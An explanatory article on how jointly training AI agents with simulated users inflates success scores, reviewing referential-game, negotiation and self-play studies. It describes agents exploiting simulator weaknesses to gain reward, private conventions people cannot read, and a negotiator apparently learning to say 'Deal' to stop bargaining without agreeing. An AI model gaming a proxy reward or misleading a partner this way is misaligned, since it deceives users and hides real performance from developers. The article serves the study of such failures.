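# When a simulated user learns an AI agent's shorthand that real users would not understand

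## How joint training can make a simulated user too easy to talk to

A user simulator is a program that plays the user in a conversation with an AI agent, the system being trained to do a job such as rebooking flights or helping someone draft a letter. Most current simulators are large language models instructed to act as a customer, a student or a patient. Developers use them to test agents and, increasingly, to train them by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries many behaviours and an algorithm makes those that earned a high reward more likely.

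Usually the simulator stays the same while the agent learns. In joint training, the simulator is trained too, often on the same reward, so both are rewarded when a task is completed. The simulator can then learn to decode the agent's shorthand, which is phrasing too terse, odd or ambiguous for an ordinary user to interpret reliably. When this happens, the agent's success rate in training rises while its usefulness to people stays the same or falls.

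### Why agents practise on simulated users

An agent that learns by trial and error needs a partner to respond to its latest message in thousands of conversations. Old transcripts cannot do this because they don't show how a customer would have answered a question that nobody asked. In one small run from *Not Every User Says It All* (2026), a four-billion-parameter model practised retail service tasks for 40 steps, with 16 tasks per step and 8 conversations per task, for a total of 5,120 conversations.

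Using real people at that scale would be expensive. For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 participants to talk to a single unchanging agent. Three people did each of 165 tasks, for a total of about 500 conversations. The small training run would have needed ten times as many conversations, each with the current version of the agent, because every update changes what the agent says. Simulation also spares people from talking to half-trained models, a safety benefit that Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) note in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*.

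### One round of training

The simplest simulator is a language model with a prompt. According to *User simulators bridge RL with real-world interaction* (Lin and Tomlin, 2025), the prompt usually contains a goal, such as swapping a pair of shoes for the next size up, and a policy for how the user behaves, such as keeping messages brief. Some developers add a persona, such as an impatient user who expects quick answers. At every turn the simulator also receives the conversation so far. The agent sees the conversation but not the goal, which it has to find out by talking to the simulator.

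In Suh and colleagues' experiments, each conversation starts from a goal taken from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. The simulator writes an opening message that fits the goal, the agent answers, and the two alternate until the simulator signals the end or has taken five turns. Two other language models, which can see the goal, each score the conversation from 0 to 10, and the average is the reward. The training algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), compares the rewards of several conversations that began from the same task and adjusts the agent's weights to make the replies in the higher-scoring ones more likely. The next round of training starts with this slightly different agent. Other set-ups don't use judge models. In τ-bench, a benchmark of airline and retail service tasks, the reward depends on whether the database ends up in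 the expected state.

The average task reward over conversations between an agent and a simulated user, J(θ, φ), depends on the agent's adjustable weights, θ, and the simulator's, φ. In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) first train the simulator on human conversations and on tasks that score how well it plays a user. They then hold φ fixed and train the agent's weights θ to raise J. Joint training on a shared reward instead changes both θ and φ to raise J.

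That difference matters because the simulator is part of the agent's environment. In reinforcement learning, a "transition function" determines what happens after each action, and Suh and colleagues note that in a conversation the user is that function. Updating the simulator on task reward therefore changes the environment in whatever direction makes this particular agent's messages succeed, and no term in J depends on how a person would have reacted.

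### What inflation measures

Simulated success is the share of tasks the agent completes when the simulator plays the user. Human success is the share of the same tasks the same agent completes when real people play the user. Inflation is simulated success minus human success.

Simulated users can greatly inflate an agent's success rate without any joint training. Phan and colleagues tested a fixed agent built on GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, on τ-bench. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of interactions with real users and in 82.4% to 84.4% when three frontier models played the user, an inflation of 18.8 to 20.8 percentage points. Neither the agent nor the simulators learned anything during the comparison, so the simulators were already easier to deal with than people. High inflation at the end of a joint training run is therefore evidence about joint training only if inflation was lower at the start.

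Inflation can also be negative. When Phan and colleagues put two small pretrained models in the user's role, the agent did 14.9 and 16.0 points worse than with people. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found both positive and negative inflation within one set of retail tasks. On tasks that the agent had failed in all five simulated runs, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with participants in the United States. On tasks where it had succeeded in three of five simulated runs, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with those participants, an inflation of 21 points. Some of this may be chance, because the researchers sorted the tasks by the same simulated runs that they compared with people, and an agent that failed a task five times partly by chance will tend to do better on it with any user. Still, an average over all tasks can hide errors in opposite directions.

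### How a phrase becomes private

Training samples the agent's wording at random, so early on the agent phrases the same request in many ways, some of them short or ambiguous. The simulator has to act on such a phrase, so it in effect guesses what the phrase means. When the guess is right, the shared reward makes the agent more likely to produce the phrase and the simulator more likely to read it that way. The simulator then guesses right more often, so the phrase brings more reward. As a result, the agent produces it more, and the simulator gets more practice at decoding it.

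The result is a private convention, a meaning that the two trained partners give a phrase but outsiders do not share. It comes from a broader process called co-adaptation, in which two jointly trained partners become better suited to each other than to anyone else.

Several ordinary features of training encourage brevity. A length penalty subtracts reward for every extra word. A token budget (a token is a word or a piece of one) can cut off a long-winded conversation before the task is done. A turn limit discourages clarifying questions, because each one uses up an exchange that the agent could have used for the task. Suh and colleagues reasonably set their limit at five turns, because 91% of WildChat conversations fit within it, but an agent under such a limit still gains by packing more into each message.

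*Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (Lazaridou and Baroni, 2020) surveys experiments in which neural networks invent signals to solve a task together. It concludes that the networks develop a code that is sufficient for the task but need not have any other desirable property. In one experiment, two networks learned to communicate which of two photographs was the target. They then did nearly as well when the experimenters replaced the photographs with random visual noise, so their signals did not mean things like "dog" or "car". Task reward alone does not favor the meaning an outsider would expect. If two meanings of a phrase work equally well between the partners, chance early in training can decide which one they settle on.

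Such codes do not become short unless training penalizes length. In another experiment in the survey, the networks used their longest messages for the most frequent inputs, the reverse of the pattern in human languages, because longer messages are easier to tell apart and nothing penalized length. A joint run with no length penalty is therefore more likely to produce odd or ambiguous phrases than clipped ones.

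Messages can also drift in meaning while remaining fluent English. Lazaridou and Baroni describe a system in which a language model kept messages grammatical, but nothing prevented "dogs" from referring to cats. They also report a subtler change, pragmatic drift, in which the trained partner infers more from a true and fluent sentence than a person would, as when "Mike has a hat" comes to mean that the hat is yellow. Many of the networks in the survey began with no language. A modern simulator begins with a strong grasp of ordinary usage, and joint training has to pull it away from that, so it should be less likely to reinvent the language wholesale. It is much less clear that this prior knowledge protects against small shifts in what an ambiguous phrase implies.

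### An invented example

Suppose an AI travel agent has to ask a customer whether an £80 refund should go to her card or become a credit for her next trip. It can ask in a full sentence, or it can write "80 back?", which leaves her to guess the two options.

Both simulated and human users understand the full sentence 95% of the time. It carries a length penalty of 0.10, so its average reward is 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85. The shorthand has no penalty, and the simulator understands it with probability p, so its average reward is p. The shorthand therefore earns more reward than the full sentence once p exceeds 0.85. At the start of training, p is 0.60. People understand the shorthand 55% of the time, and training doesn't change that.

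Let q be the share of conversations in which the agent uses the shorthand. The average reward is

J = q × p + (1 − q) × 0.85.

Joint training can raise J by changing either p or q. A small rise in p raises J by q times that amount, so the simulator's updates improve its decoding as long as the agent sometimes uses the shorthand. A small rise in q changes J by (p − 0.85) times that amount, and this factor starts at 0.60 − 0.85 = −0.25. The early updates therefore make the agent less likely to use the shorthand while making the simulator more likely to understand it. Whether a convention forms depends on how fast each side learns and how often the agent produced the phrase to begin with. If the agent drops "80 back?" quickly, no convention forms.

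If the simulator learns fast enough, p passes 0.85. Both updates then push in the same direction, and p climbs to 0.98. The agent's reward with the simulator rises from 0.85 to 0.98, so the training curve shows steady progress, but its success with people drops from 0.95 to 0.55.

| Simulator | Phrase the agent settles on | Simulated success | Human success | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained jointly, p rises from 0.60 to 0.98 | shorthand | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
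| Frozen at p = 0.60 | full sentence | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Frozen at p = 0.90 | shorthand | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.35 |

If the simulator is frozen with a 0.60 success rate at decoding the shorthand, the agent keeps using the full sentence because the shorthand never earns more reward. Freezing doesn't help if the simulator already decodes the shorthand at a rate of 0.90 before training, because the agent still switches to it. As the agent switches, its reward rises from 0.85 to 0.90 while simulated success falls from 0.95 to 0.90, so a developer who watches only the reward sees an improvement when even the simulator understands the agent less often than before.

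Without the length cost, the full sentence earns 0.95, so the shorthand no longer earns more with the simulator frozen at 0.90. With the jointly trained simulator, it still can if p reaches 0.98 while the simulator's understanding of the full sentence stays at 0.95. If joint training raised both to 0.98, the two phrases would earn the same reward, and the one that happened to be common early on would have the advantage of more practice.

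### Co-adaptation and exploitation

Two of the simulators in the table lead the agent to the same bad habit in different ways. In the joint run, the simulator changed during training. A copy saved before training would understand the shorthand only 60% of the time, so 0.38 of the inflation of 0.43 comes from what the simulator learned, and the remaining 0.05 was there from the start. The simulator frozen at 0.90 learned nothing, so all of its inflation of 0.35 is exploitation, meaning that the agent found a weakness that already existed.

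Lin and Tomlin explain that an agent tends to find such weaknesses because reinforcement learning rewards it for exploiting any unrealistic feature of the simulator. With enough training, the agent will find a message that gets the simulator to cooperate even where no person would. One of the unrealistic features they list is a simulator that understands too much from the outset. Yu, Tomlin and colleagues (2026), in *One Frozen Simulator Is Not Enough*, attribute the problem to a language model's tendency to respond in one dominant way when it plays the user. The agent then overfits to strategies that work on that type of response.

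A simulator can also become less accurate when its weights are frozen. Suh and colleagues note that a simulator trained on human conversations imitates people well only in conversations like those it has seen. As the agent changes, it can steer the conversation away from anything in that data, where the simulator's replies become unrealistic and the agent can exploit them. This resembles co-adaptation because inflation grows during training in both cases. Testing the agent with a saved copy of the original simulator can distinguish the two. In a joint run, the agent's new phrasing does worse with the saved copy than with the trained simulator. A frozen simulator is identical to its saved copy, so it shows no such gap.

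The distinction also affects the remedy. To keep an agent from exploiting a single simulator, Yu and colleagues propose training it jointly with a population of simulators, so that it cannot specialise in one partner's habits. But Suh and colleagues, citing work on the cooperative cooking game Overcooked, warn that agents trained in a co-evolving population may still converge on opaque conventions that fail with people.

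### Four ways to treat the simulator

The first row of the table covers shared-reward updating, which changes the simulator's weights in whatever direction raises the agent's task reward. Freezing keeps the simulator's weights and instructions unchanged while the agent trains, so the two cannot co-adapt, but the agent can still exploit the simulator.

A reset returns the simulator to an earlier or newly initialised state partway through training. In the invented example, it would put p back to 0.60, and the shorthand would immediately earn less than the full sentence. But by then the agent uses the shorthand almost every time, so q is close to 1 and the simulator relearns the phrase at nearly full speed. The agent rarely produces the full sentence, so it has few chances to learn that the full sentence now earns more. After a single reset, the simulator can therefore relearn the shorthand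 before the agent switches back to the full sentence. A well-timed series of resets might prevent this.

A refit retrains the simulator on human data. If those data include people's reactions to the current agent, p would move towards 0.55, the human value, but older data may not include any. Suh and colleagues built their training simulator from human conversations that date from April 2023 to May 2024 and involve only two families of OpenAI models, so the data contain no reactions to a phrase that a new agent started using last week. They suggest deploying the updated agent, collecting fresh conversations and retraining the simulator on them, but concede that this brings back the cost that simulation was supposed to avoid. "Refresh" means either a reset or a refit.

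Some systems fit none of the four. *EAU* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate coding agent that reads the training logs and rewrites the simulator's rules and persona instructions while the main agent learns. The paper calls this "asymmetric co-adaptation", but the task reward does not update the simulator's weights, and the process uses no human data. Such a simulator could still become too accommodating, because the coding agent uses rewards to decide what to change. However, the accommodation would be in written rules and settings, which a developer can read.

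## An image-picking game with co-trained, fixed and human listeners

*Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) describes an early experiment that compared joint training with freezing and tested the agents on people. A speaker was trained to describe a picture so that a listener could pick it out. The speaker corresponds to the agent, and the listener to the user. The neural networks were small, and the task is far simpler than rebooking a flight. But nearly every speaker was tested with three kinds of listener: its training partner, a machine listener that took no part in its training, and people. The experiment therefore measures inflation directly.

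### One message, two pictures

In each round, the speaker and listener both see two pictures, but only the speaker knows which is the target. The speaker sends one message, and the listener picks a picture. The speaker gets a reward of 1 if the pick is correct and −1 if it is wrong. If the message is useless, the listener can only guess, so its average accuracy is 0.50.

A true description may not help a listener pick the right picture. *Reasoning about Pragmatics with Neural Listeners and Speakers* (Andreas and Klein, 2016), which had earlier used a similar game with the same collection of pictures, gives the example of a target picture in which an owl wears a hat and sits in a tree. The other picture has no tree, so only the sentence about the tree helps the listener choose.

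Abstract Scenes is a collection of about 10,000 synthetic pictures, each with about six human captions. Many of the pictures show characters called Mike and Jenny. Lazaridou and colleagues preferred the collection to photographs because captions of a photograph often repeat one aspect of the image, whereas those in Abstract Scenes cover different characters and actions. They kept a tenth of the pictures for testing and built 1,000 easy pairs and 1,000 hard pairs from them. The two pictures in a hard pair look more alike than those in an easy pair.

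To find out how well the game can be played, the researchers had a person play the speaker, using only the existing captions. On hard pairs, human listeners picked correctly 81% of the time when the speaker could not see the other picture and 97% when the speaker could, with 50 rounds per condition. The existing captions are therefore nearly sufficient, as long as the speaker sends the right one.

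### How the speakers learned

The speakers differ in how tightly human language constrains them. The least constrained speaker learns from reward alone and builds ten-symbol messages from 100 symbols that start out meaningless. The most constrained is a captioner, which learns to imitate human captions and never receives a reward. It has a vocabulary of 2,685 words and ignores the other picture.

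Reward fine-tuning starts from the captioner and adjusts its weights to raise the listener's success rate. Nothing in that reward protects grammar, so one version adds a KL term (for Kullback–Leibler divergence), which penalises the speaker for moving away from the captioner's word choices. In the form usual in this kind of training, the penalty at each word is

KL = Σ p_new(w) × log [p_new(w) / p_old(w)].

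The sum runs over the vocabulary, p_new(w) is the tuned speaker's probability of producing word w next, and p_old(w) is the captioner's. If the two agree, the penalty is zero. If the speaker gives a probability of 0.5 to a word that the captioner gave 0.001, that word adds about 3.1 to the sum. Lazaridou and colleagues gave the term a weight of 0.1, so the word would add a penalty of about 0.31 in a game where the reward is 1 or −1. The penalty depends only on wording, so a sentence that the captioner would have produced adds nothing, whatever meaning the listener has learned to give it.

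Multi-task learning trains the speaker on captioning and the game at the same time. A weight λ sets how much captioning counts, with λ = 0.1 for weak language regularisation and λ = 1 for strong.

Reranking leaves the captioner's weights alone. The captioner proposes 20 captions for the target, and the speaker learns only which of them to send. Lazaridou and colleagues built two kinds of reranker. The product-of-experts reranker multiplies a learned preference for each caption, given both pictures, by the captioner's own probability for it raised to the power λ. With λ = 0 the second factor drops out. The noisy-channel reranker scores a caption s by

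score(s) = P(target | s, both pictures) × P(s | target picture).

The first factor is the speaker's estimate of the chance that a listener who reads the caption s will pick the target. The speaker makes this estimate by judging how well the caption matches each picture separately and comparing the results. The second factor is again the captioner's probability.

Andreas and Klein had already used a version of this method, scoring sampled captions with a listener model that had learned from human captions. In tests on people, accuracy rose from 66% with one sample to 75% with 10 and 85% with 1,000. Their final system reached 81%, against 69% for an earlier method. They recognised that a speaker optimising the judgments of an imperfect listener might find sentences that draw the right response but no longer resemble human language, so they also scored how likely an ordinary speaker would be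 to produce each sentence.

### The two machine listeners and the human test

The joint listener learns alongside the speaker. After each round, the training procedure reveals the target and adjusts the listener's weights so that it is more likely to choose that target when given that message. Unlike the simulator in the invented refund example, this listener learns from the correct answers rather than a shared reward, but it also gets better at decoding its partner's messages.

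The fixed listener learned beforehand from human captions. For each target picture, a simple rule selected the caption that shared the fewest words with the other picture's captions, and the listener learned to pick the target from that caption. Its weights then stayed unchanged. In the first experiment it was a held-out listener, which tests speakers but supplies no reward to train them.

For the human test, the researchers collected 400 answers per speaker. People can also learn a speaker's habits if they see enough of its messages, so the researchers grouped similar speakers into three sessions and mixed their messages within each one. The human scores therefore come from people who had little chance to adapt.

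### What joint training did to the scores

These are the success rates on hard pairs for the captioner and for speakers trained with a joint listener. The captioner in the table always picks the most likely next word.

| Speaker | Joint listener | Fixed listener | People | Inflation (joint minus people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 0.98 | not tested | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Captioner, no reward | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.78 | −0.01 |
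| Reward fine-tuning, no KL term | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| Reward fine-tuning, KL term | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.10 |
| Multi-task, weak regularisation | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.23 |
| Multi-task, strong regularisation | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| Product-of-experts reranker, λ = 0 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Noisy-channel reranker | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.86 | −0.03 |

Training on reward alone produced an almost perfect code that people could not read at all. The code could have been simple. Lazaridou and Baroni point out that two networks could tell pictures apart with as few as two symbols by comparing something like average pixel intensity.

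Fine-tuning gives the clearest before-and-after comparison because it starts from the captioner, which did about as well with the joint listener as with people. Without the KL term, training raised success with the joint listener from 0.77 to 0.82 and cut success with people from 0.78 to 0.62. With the KL term, success with people still fell, but by 9 points instead of 16.

The noisy-channel reranker had one of the lowest scores with its own listener but the highest with people, where it did significantly better than the captioner. Ranking these speakers by simulated success would have put the one with the unreadable code first and the weakly regularised multi-task speaker second.

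The fixed listener estimated human performance much better than the joint listeners did. Across the seven English-producing speakers in the table, its score differed from the human score by about 2 points on average, while the joint listeners' scores differed by about 13. Lazaridou and colleagues also found that the fixed listener significantly predicted human performance.

### Structural, semantic and pragmatic drift

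Some of these failures come from broken English and some from a private convention. Lazaridou and colleagues (2020) distinguish three ways a speaker's language can drift from ordinary use. Brandizzi's 2023 review of the field, *Towards More Human-Like AI Communication*, treats the first two as established and credits their paper with the third.

Structural drift is a loss of grammar and fluency. The researchers measured it by computing the log probability of each message under a language model that had no access to the pictures. A lower number means less natural English. The captioner averaged −8.6. After fine-tuning without the KL term, the average was −442, and messages such as "it is camping camping" kept repeating the last word. With the KL term, the average was −11.8.

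Semantic drift means that the words no longer fit the picture. The main measure is the same log probability, but under a model that sees the target. A supplementary measure counts the words and three-word sequences that a message shares with the human captions. The product-of-experts reranker occasionally drifted this way. For example, it sent "the tent is in the tree", using "tree" for the ground. Its log probability was only slightly lower than the captioner's, at −8.8 compared with −7.7.

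Pragmatic drift occurs when the trained partner reads more into a message than a person would. No language model can score it, because it depends on how a person would read the message in that particular game. Lazaridou and colleagues therefore use joint success minus human success as a proxy, which is called inflation here. The proxy is crude because gibberish also produces a gap between joint and human success. However, results for the multi-task speakers suggest that poor fluency is only part of the problem. Strong regularisation moved their structural score from −18.1 to −10.7, much closer to normal English, but inflation only fell from 0.23 to 0.21.

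### True captions with a private meaning

To isolate pragmatic drift, the researchers removed the other two kinds by letting the product-of-experts reranker choose only among human captions of the target picture. Every message it could send was therefore fluent English about that picture. The researchers also varied how much of the system could be trained through the game.

As training changed more components, the joint listener's scores for understanding the speaker rose, while people's fell slightly. When only the reranker learned, the joint listener scored 0.88 and people scored 0.92. When the speaker's image network could change too, the scores were 0.92 and 0.90. When both partners' image networks could change, they were 0.96 and 0.88.

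The "Mike has a hat" example comes from this work. Mike had a hat in both pictures, so a person could only guess, but the joint listener picked correctly. The researchers suggest that the sentence may have privately meant a yellow hat, or just that the target had the lower pixel intensity. A person reading the transcript would see nothing wrong with the sentence, so it would pass checks on fluency or factual accuracy.

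If training can change what both partners' image networks extract from a picture, the partners can agree on a visual feature that no caption mentions and signal it through their choice of caption. In the main runs, Lazaridou and colleagues froze the joint listener's image network "to prevent additional drift", as their appendix explains. The inflation in the table therefore arose even though the joint listener could not change what it extracted from pictures.

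### Training against the fixed listener

The researchers then retrained four of the speakers with the fixed listener supplying the reward. The first three columns repeat the joint-training results.

| Speaker | Joint listener | People | Gap | Fixed listener as reward | People | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward fine-tuning, KL term | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.06 |
| Multi-task, weak regularisation | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.23 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.12 |
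| Product-of-experts reranker, λ = 0 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.07 |
| Noisy-channel reranker | 0.83 | 0.86 | −0.03 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.01 |

Freezing the listener roughly halved the three positive gaps but eliminated none of them. The noisy-channel reranker's score was not inflated to begin with, and it stayed close to the human score in both experiments.

A smaller gap doesn't always mean a better speaker. Freezing the listener reduced the multi-task speaker's gap from 0.23 to 0.12, entirely because its success with the machine listener dropped by 14 points. Its success with people went from 0.71 to 0.68, so its training score was closer to its score with people, but its messages were no clearer. The fine-tuned speaker improved with people, from 0.69 to 0.75, but the captioner had scored 0.78 before any reward training.

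With 400 answers, a success rate near 0.70 has a standard error of √(0.70 × 0.30 / 400), or about 0.023. The difference between two such rates has a standard error of about 0.032, so it needs to reach about 0.064 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. None of the four changes in human success is that large. The gains of 0.06 and 0.05 fall just short, and the changes of −0.03 and 0.01 are well within sampling error. Machine scores are more precise if they cover all 1,000 hard pairs. On that assumption, the three gaps that remain under the fixed listener are larger than chance would explain, but only the multi-task speaker's gap clearly shrank. The other two reductions, of 0.04 each, could be due to chance. The growth from −0.04 to +0.08 in the human-caption test is well outside sampling error, again assuming 400 human answers for each version.

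The two listeners also differed in more than whether their weights were updated during the game. The fixed listener had already trained on human captions, and its image network had adapted to these pictures during that training. The paper describes no such preparation for the joint listener, whose image network stayed frozen. This probably affected the results, because on human captions selected by the word-overlap rule, the fixed listener scored 0.82, while a joint listener trained on the same kind of caption scored 0.73. Some of the benefit credited to keeping the listener fixed may therefore come from the human data. A cleaner experiment would start both runs from the same pretrained listener and update it in only one.

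### A better test than reward

The fixed listener had the same weights in both experiments, but it predicted human success less accurately when it supplied the reward. With the weakly regularised multi-task speaker, its success rate matched people's exactly, at 0.71, when it was used only for testing. It overestimated human success by 12 points when it was used to train that speaker. For the product-of-experts reranker, the gap grew from zero to 7 points. The pattern was weaker for the other two speakers. The listener overestimated human success with the fine-tuned speaker by 8 points as a test and 6 points as a reward, and its error on the noisy-channel reranker was small both times.

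This is exploitation, since the listener learned nothing during training. A listener that supplied the reward is a poor choice for the final test, because its mistakes helped select the messages it would be judging. Testing the same messages on a held-out listener and on people can show how much of the inflation is specific to the training listener and how much is common to machine listeners in general.

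Wang, White and colleagues (2021) examined the kind of mistake a frozen listener makes in *Calibrate your listeners! Robust communication-based training for pragmatic speakers*. In their game, the listener picks one of three pictures of coloured shapes, so guessing scores 33%. With a vocabulary of 15 relevant words, speakers scored 90% on new games with the listener that had trained them and 80% with a held-out listener. With a vocabulary of about 51,000 tokens, the scores were 94% and 36%, and only 1% of the tokens the speakers used were related to the captions. The frozen listener was highly confident about strings unlike its training data, so nonsense could earn as much reward as "red circle".

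Averaging the judgments of several listeners reduced the problem. Each listener had learned from different data, so they disagreed about nonsense, and their average judgment of it was less confident. With 30 listeners, the share of relevant tokens rose from 1% to 48%, and the gap between scores with training and held-out listeners narrowed. Wang and colleagues did not test any of these speakers on people.

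Training a speaker with a frozen listener can still make its messages more useful to people. In *Cross-Domain Image Captioning with Discriminative Finetuning*, Dessì, Bevilacqua and colleagues (2023) tuned a captioner to help CLIP, a frozen model that matches text with images, find the right picture among 100. When people had to pick the right picture from ten similar ones, they succeeded 36.2% of the time with the original captions, 47.6% with the tuned ones and 42.8% with human captions, which came from web pages and were often vague out of context. The tuned captions named colours and visible objects. CLIP had learned from 400 million pairs of images and text, which gave it a far broader grounding than a few thousand scenes would, and the original captions left plenty of room for improvement. Even so, Dessì and colleagues suggest alternating between retrieval models during training so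 that the captioner is less likely to overfit one model's quirks.

One experiment with a larger speaker produced both outcomes. In *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze*, Wright and Suhr (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter vision-language model to refer to objects in photographs. Frozen listeners provided the reward, and a different model, Qwen2.5-VL, served as a held-out listener. When the reward depended only on whether the listener found the object, human success rose from 75.2% to 86.0%, and the average description grew from 15.4 to 18.1 words.

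One reward favoured brevity by crediting only the words up to the point where the listener first located the object. With a stock model as listener, descriptions shrank to two words and human success fell to 66.8%. The held-out model's success rate barely changed, from 45.7% before training to 46.2% afterwards. The two tests count success differently, so their levels are not comparable, but only the human score fell. Passing a test with a held-out model therefore does not guarantee that people will understand the descriptions.

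The choice of frozen listener also mattered. Wright and Suhr tried a second one, trained on recordings of where people look as they hear each word of a description. With the same reward, it led to descriptions of 4.2 words and human success of 73.3%. They note that the stock listener can interpret image coordinates, which people cannot, so it may reward phrases that mean nothing to people. Training the speakers also required a KL term. Without it, one speaker's reward kept rising late in training while its descriptions collapsed to one or two tokens.

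All of these games stop after one description. In the 2020 game, a person who reads "Mike has a hat" has two pictures to choose from and can't ask what else Mike is wearing. In a conversation, a question could clear up an ambiguous message, which would narrow the gap between simulated and human success. But a conversation also gives jointly trained partners more turns to develop conventions, including ones about when to ask and what a short answer implies.

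## Negotiation and visual question games tested with people

In 2017, two groups trained small neural networks to hold multi-turn conversations, one about dividing up items and the other about identifying a photograph. Both groups later tested their agents with people in place of the training partner. The results are early evidence on how well training with a simulated partner carries over to people, although neither group had people try both an agent trained jointly with its partner and one trained with a frozen partner.

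### Splitting books, hats and balls

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) built a bargaining game in which two players compete for points by dividing a shared set of five to seven items, a mix of books, hats and balls. Each player has private point values for the items, which always add up to 10, so a ball might be worth two points to one player and nothing to the other. They chat in free text until one of them marks the deal as done, and then each separately enters the split they think they agreed on. If their entries conflict, or if they give up after ten turns, both score zero.

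The researchers collected 5,808 conversations between people and trained a network to imitate them. Given one player's item values, the network learned to predict every word of the conversation and then the final split. It produced fluent English but settled for poor deals, so the researchers improved it with reinforcement learning. One copy of the network learned by negotiating with a second copy that never changed. The learning copy's reward was its score relative to a running average.

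### Why only one copy learned

Lewis and colleagues made an early decision to freeze the training partner because they had found that updating both copies made the language diverge from human language. They give no scores, perplexity figures or human tests for the joint run, so their remark can't show how far the language drifted or what harm the drift did. Facebook's *Deal or No Deal? Training AI Bots to Negotiate* explains that the researchers kept one model fixed during training to avoid this divergence, contrary to press stories that Facebook shut the bots down for inventing a language.

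The fixed partner was one of two safeguards. The other was an update on human conversations, which the learning copy received after every four reinforcement learning updates. The paper does not test the safeguards separately, so either could have kept the agent's English intact.

A fixed partner also leaves the agent's own wording free to change. In *Hierarchical Text Generation and Planning for Strategic Dialogue* (2017), Yarats and Lewis therefore separated what to say from how to say it. Their network first picks one of 50 learned message types and then turns it into words. Reinforcement learning adjusts only the choice of type. *Dialog without Dialog Data* (2020) likewise credits a fixed speaker, along with two other changes, with helping to prevent drift in a visual question game. In one comparison, the three together cut perplexity, a measure of unnatural language, to less than a quarter.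 *Interactive Reinforcement Learning for Object Grounding via Self-Talking* (2017) trained both bots in a similar game, observed drift, and added reward terms for the kinds of dialogue the researchers wanted.

### Better deals with the model, fewer with people

Lewis and colleagues tested four negotiators on new sets of items, against the fixed imitation model and against people. Two of the negotiators used rollouts, a form of planning. Before each message, a negotiator using rollouts drafts ten candidates, simulates five continuations of the conversation for each, and sends the candidate with the best expected score. In this table, inflation is the difference between the deal rates against the model and against people, in percentage points.

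| Negotiator | Score with model | Score with people | Deals with model | Deals with people | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 | 4.7 | 87.9% | 76.5% | 11.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 | 4.3 | 89.9% | 67.3% | 22.6 |
| Rollouts | 7.3 | 5.2 | 92.9% | 72.1% | 20.8 |
| Both | 8.3 | 4.6 | 94.4% | 57.2% | 37.2 |

Reinforcement learning raised the score with the model by 1.7 points and lowered the score with people by 0.4. The table has no error bars, so the drop could be chance, but the gain showed no sign of carrying over to people. The paper's claim that reinforcement learning beat imitation in negotiations with people holds only for completed deals, where the average rose from 6.2 to 6.4, and imitation did better when failed negotiations were counted as zero.

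The best negotiator, which used both methods, scored 4.6 points against people, who scored 4.2. When two people negotiated with each other, they averaged 6.0 points and reached a deal 80.1% of the time. The negotiator and the people it faced therefore both scored lower than people negotiating with each other, although Facebook's account reports that the negotiator matched human negotiators.

Lewis and colleagues mostly blame the failed deals on aggressive tactics. The trained negotiators tended to rephrase the same demand every turn, which worked better on the imitation model than on people, who often walked away with nothing rather than give in. The negotiators were exploiting the imitation model, and their messages were mostly clear.

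The negotiator that used both methods had one habit that resembles a private convention. It often opened a message with "Deal" or "I agree" and then made a counter-offer, which frustrated people. The researchers suggest that in the human conversations, these openings usually came at the end, and the other player rarely kept bargaining after them. The negotiator could then have learned to say "Deal" to stop its partner from bargaining, whether or not they had agreed. A negotiator can learn this habit from a frozen partner because the partner already associates the word with the end of a negotiation.

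Rollouts alone raised inflation from 11.4 to 20.8 points without changing the network's weights. A system that plans with an unrealistic model of the user can therefore exploit that model's weaknesses without further training.

### What perplexity measures here

Lewis and colleagues also measured how far the trained negotiators had moved from human language. Perplexity is

PPL = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(wᵢ)),

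where N is the number of words and p(wᵢ) is the probability that the network gave to each word in a human message, given what came before. A network that always hesitated between five equally likely words would have a perplexity of 5. Reinforcement learning raised perplexity on the test conversations from 5.47 to 5.86, so the network gave each human word about 7% less probability on average.

This is a small change, and a second measure did not confirm it. Lewis and colleagues had each negotiator rank 2,083 human messages by how well they fitted the conversation. The message the person had sent ranked 522nd on average before reinforcement learning, 518th afterwards and 844th with rollouts. They point out that a negotiator can diverge from human messages because it bargains differently, not because its English is worse. All these figures come from agents that trained with the fixed partner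 or did no reinforcement learning, so they don't show how much updating both copies would have changed the language.

### The same game with a larger model

In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) used the same game with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, and did update both players. In each round of training, two identical copies of the model played 500 games. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the conversations with above-average scores, and both players used the new version in the next round. They trained one model on the original game and another on a cooperative version in which each player receives the sum of both players' points.

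Before training and after ten rounds, the researchers measured how often games ended in a deal.

| Game | Partner | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Copy of the model | 6.8% | 96.4% |
| Original | People | 13.3% | 76.5% |
| Cooperative | Copy of the model | 6.8% | 91.0% |
| Cooperative | People | 32.7% | 64.0% |

Joint updating made the model far more useful to people but also increased inflation, from −6.5 to 19.9 points in the original game and from −25.9 to 27.0 in the cooperative one. The untrained model did badly with its copy because their errors compounded, whereas people could correct it.

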